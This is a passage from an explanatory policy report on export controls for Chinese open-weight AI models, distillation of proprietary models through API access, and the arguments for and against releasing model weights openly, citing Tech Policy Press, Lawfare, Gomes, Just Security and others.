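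Some American officials have suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table," and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions, Lawfare reported. Sanctions might keep Chinese models off American cloud services, but a buyer elsewhere could still run them on its own computers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

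### Distillation

A customer can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. According to Tech Policy Press, some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation of proprietary American models.

Access through accounts is otherwise the easiest form of export to control, but distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers, weakens that control. Closing an account stops new answers but does not recover the old ones. Limits on each customer are also easy to evade. If every account could request 1,000 answers a day, someone with 10,000 accounts could collect 10 million a day. Providers can check identities and look for accounts that act together, although a large company's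 employees may show a similar pattern. The developer still needs chips and a capable model of its own to train, so chip controls can slow distillation even when access controls fail.

### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights argue that restrictions can make AI less safe. Gomes expects people who lose legal access to turn to unapproved tools or foreign providers, where nobody can monitor them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) favors a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Researchers can also examine and adapt an open model without its developer's permission.

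The access argument for open models is particularly strong for poorer countries. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the processors generally used for AI. A government without a large data center can still run a small open model on ordinary servers and keep its citizens' data at home. No foreign supplier can switch that model off, which matters more after the order against Fable. Just Security adds that shutting down American open-weight development would probably push these users toward Chinese models without slowing China down.

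These benefits do not require developers to publish every model. The case for publishing is strongest for models that add little to the dangerous abilities already available, and weakest for one that would give many people a new way to cause mass harm, because the developer cannot undo the release. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but supports holding them to the same risk-reduction requirements as closed ones. A developer could first offer a new model over the internet, watch for misuse, and publish the weights later if outside testers found no serious danger.

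Gomes would instead allow wide distribution and rely on chips that verify how people are using a model, along with an international body similar to the IAEA. That would preserve access, but many existing chips can't verify use, and small open models can run on ordinary computers.

A law requiring a license to publish weights could also face a challenge in American courts. Vagle (2026) writes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.
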